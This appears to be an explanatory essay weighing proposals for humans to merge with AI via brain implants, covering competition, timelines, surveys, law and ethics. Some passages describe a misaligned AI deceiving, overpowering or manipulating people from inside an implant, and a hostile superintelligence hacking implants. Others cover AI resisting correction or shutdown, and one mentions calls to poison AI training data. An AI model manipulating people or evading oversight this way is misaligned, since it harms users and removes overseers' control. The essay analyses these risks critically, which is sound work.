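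Russell argues that something like this already happens on social media. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks this has pushed users towards more extreme views. The size of that effect is debatable, but the incentive exists, and software that could stimulate the brain would have a much more direct way to change people.

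| | People merge with it | People stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shares people's goals | Safe, and people take part in what it does | Safe, though people may have little to do |
| The AI has other goals | It can influence people from the inside | It has to persuade, deceive or overpower them |

Merging with a dangerous AI would not make people safe. A safe merger seems to require an aligned AI, and people with an aligned AI would need much less protection.

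People might still want to matter. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that even if AI killed nobody and no dictator used it to seize power, people could end up as pets. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that this might not be so bad, since he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults ran the world in ways he didn't understand. Buterin answered that many people who are rich enough to retire keep working because they want to do bigger things. Both may be right about different people. But Buterin's point supports letting ambitious people merge if they want to, not the much stronger claim that humanity must merge to survive.

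Musk also wants to prevent governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. Solving alignment would not remove this concern, since an AI that faithfully obeyed one company could be dangerous to everyone else. Spreading power more widely would require many people to have access to very capable AI, but they could use it through a phone without merging with it.

### Keeping human judgement in the loop

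The best reply is that alignment comes in degrees. If future AI is mostly reliable but sometimes goes wrong, a closer connection might help people supervise it or teach it what they value.

Much of what people know is hard to put into words. Ball suggests that an AI with enough access to brain data might describe what its user wants better than the user could. This would fit Russell's own proposal for safe AI, which is to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do. That uncertainty gives a machine reason to let people correct it or switch it off. Brain signals could give it more evidence of what people want.

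Buterin hopes that implants would also help people keep up. According to FXStreet (2023), he suggested that they could cut the round-trip time for a signal between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and so preserve "meaningful agency". But a faster link would not make the person think faster. If an AI took 1,000 actions a second and its supervisor needed three seconds to think, the supervisor would be judging 3,000 actions at a time from a summary written by the machine.

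Judging by Muskwiki, an unsigned wiki about his ideas, Musk hopes a faster connection between brains and computers would keep AI coupled to the collective will of humanity. But people want conflicting things, and a higher data rate wouldn't settle whose wishes the AI should follow.

For partial integration to protect people, several things would have to be true:

- People would have to spot the AI's mistakes better through an implant than on a screen.
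- The AI could not have the power to alter the judgement that was checking it.
- The AI would have to accept correction, including being switched off.
- Organisations that kept people in the loop would have to survive competition from those that didn't.

The second condition is a problem for a full merger. A supervisor is most useful when the AI cannot change what the supervisor thinks, which favours a device that reads from the brain but never writes to it. The form of integration most likely to protect people therefore stops well short of making them a single thinker with the AI.

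### Which would be ready first?

In the 2018 interview, Musk thought his plan would probably take "on the order of a decade", or until about 2028. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described medical uses as a stepping stone to the larger aim. Neuralink is still at the medical stage, since its first pivotal trial is for people with ALS.

AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that researchers will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. Someone who received the implant in December 2026 would finish the trial in December 2028. Lifland and colleagues think AI may outperform top human experts before 2028, which would be about a year before the first patient completes this trial of a device for controlling computers.

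To protect humanity, a working device would also have to reach a very large number of people. At ten million implants a year, surgeons would need a century to reach a billion people. That yearly figure is more than thirteen times the total number of cochlear implants the NIDCD had counted worldwide by the end of 2019.

Wiblin suggested in 2024 that timing was a problem, because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and brain interfaces would take longer. Forecasts have since shifted toward his view. Superhuman AI might design better implants very quickly, but people would then be relying on an AI they didn't yet trust to design their protection against it. They would have little need for that protection if they had good reason to trust the AI with their brains.

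Ball's preferred technology could spread faster. He thinks a merger might need only devices worn outside the body, such as earphones that pick up electrical activity from the brain. These would require no surgery, and companies already sell earphones by the million. The devices might well be ready in time to make AI easier to use, but the signals they detect are coarse and would not give the AI its owner's goals.

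### Would a merger last?

Even if people merged soon enough, and with machines that shared their goals, Wiblin doubts that they would stay merged. He compares merging to building a machine around a bird to cross the Atlantic, where the bird would only slow the machine down. He expects that the business and military competition that pushed people to adopt AI would also push them to remove the human part.

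Buterin replies that flying is easy to specify, while success in human affairs often depends on politics, alliances and deception, which people evolved to handle. He adds that AI developers are already building an aeroplane around a bird, because they train their systems on text and video that people made. This explains well why human thinking has been useful to AI, but a machine that has learned from a million human conversations can use what it learned without being connected to a living person. Buterin accepts that competition might eventually select against consciousness.

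Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" describes how that could happen. In his first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so minds become increasingly standardised.

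An upload that needs to do its accounts finds it cheaper to buy time on a specialised arithmetic module than to keep its own. It then hires a language module that expresses its thoughts better than it could. Finally, it hires an executive module to examine its goals and manage its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the outsourcers outcompete them.

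Each purchase in this scenario makes sense to the buyer, but together the purchases could eliminate consciousness without anyone deciding to. The resulting society could contain structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything today, but nobody who feels anything. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", which might have enormous wealth but no one to benefit from it. He doesn't object to silicon minds, which could matter just as much as ours if they were conscious. He also allows that modules might work best in bundles resembling a human mind, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

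In his second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, everyone stays conscious but life loses most of what makes it worthwhile. Today people spend time on jokes, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and their children, partly because these interests helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, minds that take time off for music might lose out to minds that work without a break at dull, repetitive tasks, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

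A small advantage would be enough for tireless specialists to overtake merged people who keep their hobbies. Suppose the merged people own 99% of wealth and their share grows at 3% a year, while the specialists own the other 1% and theirs grows at 5%. The specialists would catch up after about 240 years, and after 500 the merged people would own less than 1%. Digital minds that could copy themselves might overtake them much faster.

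Bostrom considers one reason for hope, that apparently useless behaviour can have a purpose. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit and dancing may also signal fitness. But digital minds might not reproduce sexually, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

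He also suggests a safeguard called the safety pact, in which an upload could, before changing itself, give a trusted copy the power to reverse the change if the original would not have approved of the result. This might prevent a mind from accidentally drifting into something it would have hated. But it would not remove the competitive pressure, since a rival that skipped the checks could improve itself faster.

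Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe that evolution would lead to either scenario by default, and none to believe that it wouldn't. Even so, the scenarios expose a serious weakness in the argument that merging would protect people. If people must merge because merged minds are more productive, then merged minds must later discard their human parts once that becomes more productive. Society could make rules against this, but rules strong enough to stop merged people from losing their humanity to competition might also have been strong enough to protect unmerged people. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process in the long run.

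Merging might also reduce the number of people. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) suggests that extreme technology could lead people to combine with one another into ever fewer beings. Its examples come mostly from fiction, so this is only a possibility.

### Merged people and everyone else

Musk has said that merging would be a choice, and Vice quotes him calling it "not a mandatory thing". But if people who decline are left behind, as he also says, many would feel they had no choice. Ball expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He hopes people will be able to refuse for religious, medical, family or other reasons, and he worries most about whether they will. He is generally sceptical of regulation, but he doubts that markets alone could preserve the option and thinks governments would eventually have to protect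 people who refuse.

Altman's reasoning makes the position of unmerged people look worse. If two groups that both want to dominate must come into conflict, merged and unmerged people could too. In Musk's comparison, the unmerged would be in the place of the gorillas whose habitat humans took over. Each person who merged for safety would make everyone else a little less safe, giving them a stronger reason to merge even if they didn't want to.

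Merged people might treat the unmerged much better than humans have treated gorillas. At least at first, they would have unmerged parents, children and friends, and they would remember being unmerged themselves. The unmerged would probably also be the majority for a long time, so they could outvote merged people in a democracy. Family ties and friendships between the two groups could weaken after several generations, especially if merged people changed their own motives or rarely needed anything from anyone else.

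Access may be unequal even among people who want to merge. Truthdig predicts that the billionaires who control superintelligence would keep most people out of any digital utopia. That is far from certain, because companies often make more money by selling to everyone, as they did with phones. But a company could profit from selling the public a cheap implant while reserving a much better one for its owners, who would then be far more capable than most people.

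### Vendors and attackers

A merged person would depend on whoever supplied the AI. Musk wants to keep large corporations from having exclusive control of intelligence, but Neuralink is itself a corporation, and its customers could not easily switch to a competitor. The company might raise its prices, stop supporting an old model or go bankrupt.

Governments would be interested in the data. Ball asks what a subpoena or search warrant would look like once devices held records of people's minds, and he argues for stronger legal protection before they do. An uploaded mind would be even more exposed. Truthdig raises the possibility that a dictator could torture one indefinitely, since software does not age and the victim might never die.

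Hacking is a particular problem for the argument that merging would protect people. Ball prefers wearable devices partly because of cybersecurity. People can take off compromised earphones, but someone with a compromised implant may need an operation and may not realise that anything is wrong. If a hundred million people had the same model, one flaw could affect all of them. A hostile superintelligence would presumably be the best hacker in the world. Without implants, it would have to persuade, bribe or trick people, and some would refuse. Implants that wrote to the brain might let it skip that step.

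### An earlier mistake?

Russell thinks the technical obstacles to a merger could be overcome, partly because the brain is so good at learning to use new devices. But he objects that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

This doesn't show that a merger would fail, because a way out of danger can work even for the people who caused it. But superhuman AI does not exist yet, and some of the people who recommend merging with it are trying to build it. Altman's company, for example, is trying to build the machines that he thinks people may have to merge with.

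He wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. In the same essay, he called for worldwide coordination to prepare for the merge. A safe merger would need a great deal of coordination to ensure that the AI was aligned, the implants were secure, and people who refused them could still live decently. Governments that could agree on all that might also agree to build superhuman AI more slowly, or not to build it until they knew how to control it.

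## Could humanity choose to remain unmerged?

Any decision to stop short of a merger, or of superhuman AI, would have to last. Bostrom considers a broader version of this problem in "The Future of Humanity", where he asks whether people might give up technological development before it made them posthuman. He sees four difficulties:

1. Enough people would have to turn against innovation, which at present looks inexorable.
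2. The decision would have to hold everywhere, so that no country or underground movement carried on.
3. It would have to survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
4. The means of achieving all this must not themselves make people posthuman. If a government changed everyone's motives with mind-control technology, or used global surveillance to keep humanity on a set path, life might change as deeply as the forbidden technology would have changed it.

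Refusing to merge would be easier than giving up technology, because the refusal could survive exceptions as long as the few people with implants did not gain power over the rest. A refusal that lasted only a century would also outlast nearly everyone now alive. A permanent ban would be harder to maintain, because even a small yearly chance that it collapses adds up over thousands of years.

### Cloning, gene editing and the bomb

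Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. This restraint has needed little enforcement. The UN General Assembly's 2005 call for a prohibition is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Restraint has been easy mainly because few people want a clone. Cloning carries a high risk of miscarriage and birth defects, and cloning people would give a country no advantage over its neighbours.

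Editing the genes of embryos has more appeal, and restraint has been weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In a 2020 review, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions. The case shows that one determined scientist can break a widely shared rule without ending it. The rule will be harder to uphold if editing becomes safe. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing.

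Nuclear weapons give their owners an obvious advantage, so they are a better guide to what happens when restraint puts a country at a disadvantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Many governments decided not to build a bomb because of treaties, inspections and the protection of powerful allies. Giving up the bomb has been much rarer, and only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

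AI may be harder to restrain than any of these. It could bring commercial as well as military advantages, and ordinary people already find it useful. The largest data centres are about as conspicuous as uranium enrichment plants, so inspectors could monitor them. But a thief can copy a finished AI model, which nobody can do with uranium, and better algorithms may reduce the amount of hardware a secret project needs.

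Whether countries kept an agreement would also depend on what their leaders believed about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who think that the first country to build it could easily disarm its rivals and then dominate them indefinitely. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to cheat, and to suspect others of cheating. Other experts expect people to lose control of superintelligence, in which case the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else. Leaders who were sure of that would see nothing to gain from cheating, although they might still worry that less certain rivals would cheat.

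Merging with AI could be much easier to renounce than AI itself. In chess, and in most of the trials of medical diagnosis, a person eventually added little or nothing to the best machines. If the same is true of merged minds, a country that refused to merge its citizens with AI would give up about as little as one that refused to clone them. Refusing would be harder if implants gave soldiers or scientists a real advantage over machines alone. Even if people could abstain, that would not protect them from the machines, and they would still need a way to live alongside them.

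### How unmerged people might last

The simplest hope is that people will build very capable AI and keep telling it what to do. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for a "humanist superintelligence" of this kind in November 2025. People would choose the goals, the machines would do the work within limits, and people could still correct them or switch them off. This could fail if the machines stop obeying. The experts whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "extinction doctrine" think developers are not on track to have methods of control by the time they build superintelligence. It could also fail if the machines obey perfectly but only a few people give the orders.

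Another possibility is a singleton that protects people from competition. Bostrom proposes one in "The Future of Human Evolution" to keep minds like the Mindless Outsourcers from displacing those he calls eudaemonic, which still care about things like friendship and art. He rejects the alternative of preventing the more efficient minds from ever arising. Careful checks could catch copying errors, but minds would still change in unexpected ways as they learned, improved themselves or exchanged parts. Some people alive today would willingly give up their leisure to get ahead. Preventing every dangerous change might require a "fossilized" society that banned all experimentation.

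He therefore relies on taxes and subsidies, which he prefers to a ban on outsourcing because a ban would sacrifice a lot of useful work. He doubts a free market would preserve eudaemonic minds by itself. Even if nobody stole from them, their values might drift. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend their money on something else.

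A government could use the same tools to preserve unmerged humans, though that is not Bostrom's particular aim, by taxing machine-run companies to support people who kept ordinary brains. The policy would have to cover the world to survive competition between countries, but this would not require a world state. Bostrom's possible singletons include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a benevolent superintelligent machine, and a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave people largely alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules.

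The obvious danger of a singleton is that nobody could remove a bad one. Amadori and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who warn that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Bostrom's two papers are also in tension. In the one on evolution, he suggests that better surveillance or lie detection could help a singleton form, and that advanced beings might guarantee their loyalty to an alliance through mind-scanning and control of their own motives. In the other, he warns that similar methods could make a society posthuman. A singleton might therefore save people from merging with AI but change the human condition in another way.

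Unmerged people could also live in their own communities, as the Amish do. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their numbers are growing quickly, although they reject or restrict much modern technology. They didn't have to persuade anyone else to give up cars, but they did need other people to tolerate their way of life. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Alexander describes an optimistic future in Astral Codex Ten in which AIs and cyborgs colonise the galaxy while most humans who survive stay on Earth.

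Such communities last only while more powerful outsiders leave them alone. In the Andaman Islands, Indian law forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, and the hunter-gatherers there have survived. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British founded a colony in 1858. Disease and violence followed, and only a few dozen remain. Unmerged people could be in either position, and they might not be able to influence which.

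Biological enhancement could improve human brains without adding machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has proposed halting its development and making some people more intelligent to give them a better chance of solving the problem. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by about 11 points if scientists understood the relevant genes well enough. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points with the genetic knowledge then available. A child conceived today would be a teenager in 2045. Such enhancement might help people govern themselves over several generations, but it cannot keep up with machines that improve every few months. If it conferred a large advantage, parents might feel forced to use it.

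| Arrangement | How it could fail | Posthuman in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI under human direction | People lose control, or a few people keep all of it | Probably, if AI greatly extends life or ends most suffering |
| A singleton that protects people | It becomes a tyranny that nobody can remove | Probably, and perhaps because of surveillance alone |
| Separate human communities | Outsiders stop tolerating them | Not on the inside, though the world around them would be |
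| Biological enhancement | It is too slow, or competition makes it compulsory | Only if abilities or lifespans go far beyond today's range |

If an AI obeyed humans, people would soon tell it to cure ageing and depression. Someone who objects only to merging could welcome the cures, but someone who wants human life to stay as it is would have to oppose them too.

### What people say they want

Most Americans do not want to merge with AI, judging by surveys. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked about the widespread use of "computer chip implants in the brain" that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. It surveyed 10,260 US adults in late 2021, according to Gizmodo. Of these, 56% thought the implants would be bad for society, 13% thought they would be good, and 31% were not sure. For themselves, 78% would not want an implant and 20% would.

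Support depended heavily on what the implant was for, and fell as the uses moved from medicine towards a link with machines:

| Use of a brain implant | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing movement for people who are paralysed | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

Some of the opposition might soften. Of those surveyed, 59% said enhancement would be more acceptable if users could turn its effects on and off, and 53% said the same about implants that needed no surgery. The wearable devices Dean Ball favours would meet both conditions. Among highly religious people, 81% said the implants would be meddling with nature and cross a line, while people with low religious commitment were evenly divided.

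These results suggest that most people would refuse, but their refusal may not be enough to stop the technology, which is Bostrom's first difficulty. One in five American adults is more than 50 million people, enough to create a market. Pew Research Center also found that 60% expected most people to feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread. Some of the eager minority are rich and influential. Olson reports in *Boosting your brain with a chip carries a price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment their intelligence.

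British results look more favourable to enhancement. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 adults, conducted between December 2023 and March 2024. Respondents were asked which types of BCI they would personally consider for various purposes, and could choose more than one. To improve abilities such as memory and attention, about 13% would consider a device that required surgery, 48% would consider one that did not, and 45% would consider neither. For complete paralysis, 78% would consider a device that required surgery.

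The British sample was not typical of the country. Two-thirds were atheists, two-thirds had a degree, and most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a more representative American sample in late 2024. In the Prolific group, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, against 66% in the other group. If British Prolific users are similarly relaxed about technology, the true figures for enhancement could be lower.

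Few surveys ask about a merger directly, but a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, came close. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of Americans supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading minds to computers. The wording probably inflated some of these figures. In the same survey, 71% said they supported government regulation to slow AI when asked if they supported it, but 37% said they opposed it when asked if they opposed it. These figures total 108%, so some people seem to agree with whatever statement they see. A third of the public thought that artificial general intelligence already existed in 2023, so respondents may have had very different ideas of what an AI-enhanced human would be.

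The newest survey on brain devices covers milder technology. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reported on a survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of those surveyed, 39% were interested in non-invasive sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology, so it has an interest in finding demand, and interest in a headband that tracks sleep is weak evidence of willingness to merge with AI.

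People are also uneasy about AI itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that Americans are generally open to AI in healthcare but largely want a person to review what it does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

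People's behavior may matter more than what they tell pollsters. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey that asked American adults to choose between two statements: 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% that it will help them find greater purpose by freeing them from routine ones. In the same survey, 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Each person can reasonably decide that their own use makes no difference to where society is heading, which is Bostrom's free-rider problem again. Even sincere and widespread opposition to a merger could therefore fail to prevent one.

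### Laws on brains and machines

Lawmakers have begun to regulate neurotechnology, but mostly to protect its users. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They called for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advised against non-medical use by children, and warned employers against using brain data to monitor productivity.

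In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-sensing headsets, to delete data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025.

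None of these measures prohibits merging, and by making brain devices safer, they may even make more people willing to try them. Laws that protect people who refuse are more relevant to staying unmerged. According to Pew Research Center, some American states have banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants. Such a law would stop a company from ordering an accountant to get an implant, but not from promoting a colleague who worked faster with one.

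Governments and companies have also made commitments about AI, though usually narrow ones. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Amadori and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI treat help with biological weapons and cyberattacks as red lines in their voluntary safety policies. These commitments could prevent particular disasters, but keeping people in charge of an economy run mainly by machines would take much broader ones. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

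### Does the status quo deserve protection?

Even if people could remain as they are, they might be wrong to want to. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a way to detect status quo bias, or mere attachment to the familiar. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that human intelligence is already at or near its best possible level, and ought to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

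Bostrom and Ord then imagine a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, so people take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to compensate. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to prevent this. If so, it is hard to see why higher intelligence would have been bad in the first place.

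The test works well against objections to raising intelligence, but much less well against objections to merging. Intelligence can go up or down, whereas a merger could affect a person's privacy, independence, desires and perhaps survival all at once. Someone might oppose both compulsory implants and the abolition of writing because each would do serious damage, without believing that today's relationship with machines is perfect. They can also object that the change itself is risky. People who wait can still get an implant later, but nobody can restore a brain that has been sliced up for uploading. This is a good reason for caution, though it weakens as the technology is shown to work safely.

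The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objects to radical enhancement because he thinks it threatens equal rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that these rights rest on a shared human nature, an essential quality he calls "Factor X" that remains when people set aside differences such as race, beauty and intelligence. He fears that if biotechnology divided humanity into groups with different natures, the stronger group would stop treating the weaker as equals. Critics reply that he never identifies Factor X precisely, and that the law already gives equal rights to people with very unequal abilities. But his fear doesn't depend on the theory, because powerful groups have often denied rights to others over differences far smaller than those a merger could create.

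The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that people value some experiences because of the kind of beings they are, and could lose those experiences by becoming something else. For example, if a woman who loves playing chess with her brother got an implant that let her calculate every game to the end, she might gain new interests that he couldn't understand, but she would lose one of the best parts of her week. An enhanced person could reply that adults don't regret losing their taste for nursery games. Agar's argument therefore can't show that the enhanced life would be worse for the person living it, but it does show that someone can reasonably decline that life, without any bias towards the status quo, because it would take away things they already love.

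Agar also offers a practical argument against uploading. If machines can't be conscious, a person who uploads loses everything. If they can, the person gains a longer and more capable life, but medicine may by then offer much of that without the risk. The argument is persuasive for a healthy person with other options but has little force for someone about to die anyway.

Stewart (2024) offers a different defence of human leadership in *The human biological advantage over AI*, warning of a "lure of surrender", the temptation to hand the world to something cleverer because people have run it badly. Stewart argues that reliable ethics requires beings who can feel pain and love through a biological nervous system, and that an AI without one would only imitate empathy, as a psychopath does. The argument depends on the assumption that no machine could ever have such feelings, which is one of the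 main points in dispute. People with healthy nervous systems have also committed most of history's atrocities. If Stewart is right, that is a reason to reject uploads but not every merger, because someone with an implant would still have a body and could still suffer.

The dispute is most bitter over whether preferring humans is a prejudice at all. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) sides with "Team Human". Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve human life, but opposes technology meant to replace humans with digital posthumans. Torres urges readers to resist AI companies through boycotts, protests, regulation and data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the data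 AI systems learn from).

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes a position between Page's and Torres's. He could accept AI successors that were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. But he thinks that if an alien fleet were coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, even Page would want humanity to fight back, though the aliens might be wiser than people and have hopes and dreams of their own. He adds that Native Americans were not being racist when they wanted to stop colonists from wiping them out. Alexander concludes that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force.

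His example is a convincing defence of people who already exist, but it leaves open whether there must always be humans. Suppose that over several centuries people freely chose to have digital descendants instead of biological children. No one's rights would have been violated. Someone who still objected would need a different reason, such as doubt that the descendants could feel anything, or love for human life in particular. People who want to preserve a language or a species of whale have a similar love, and few would call it a prejudice. Love for human life would justify keeping some humans in the world, but not forcing everyone to remain human.
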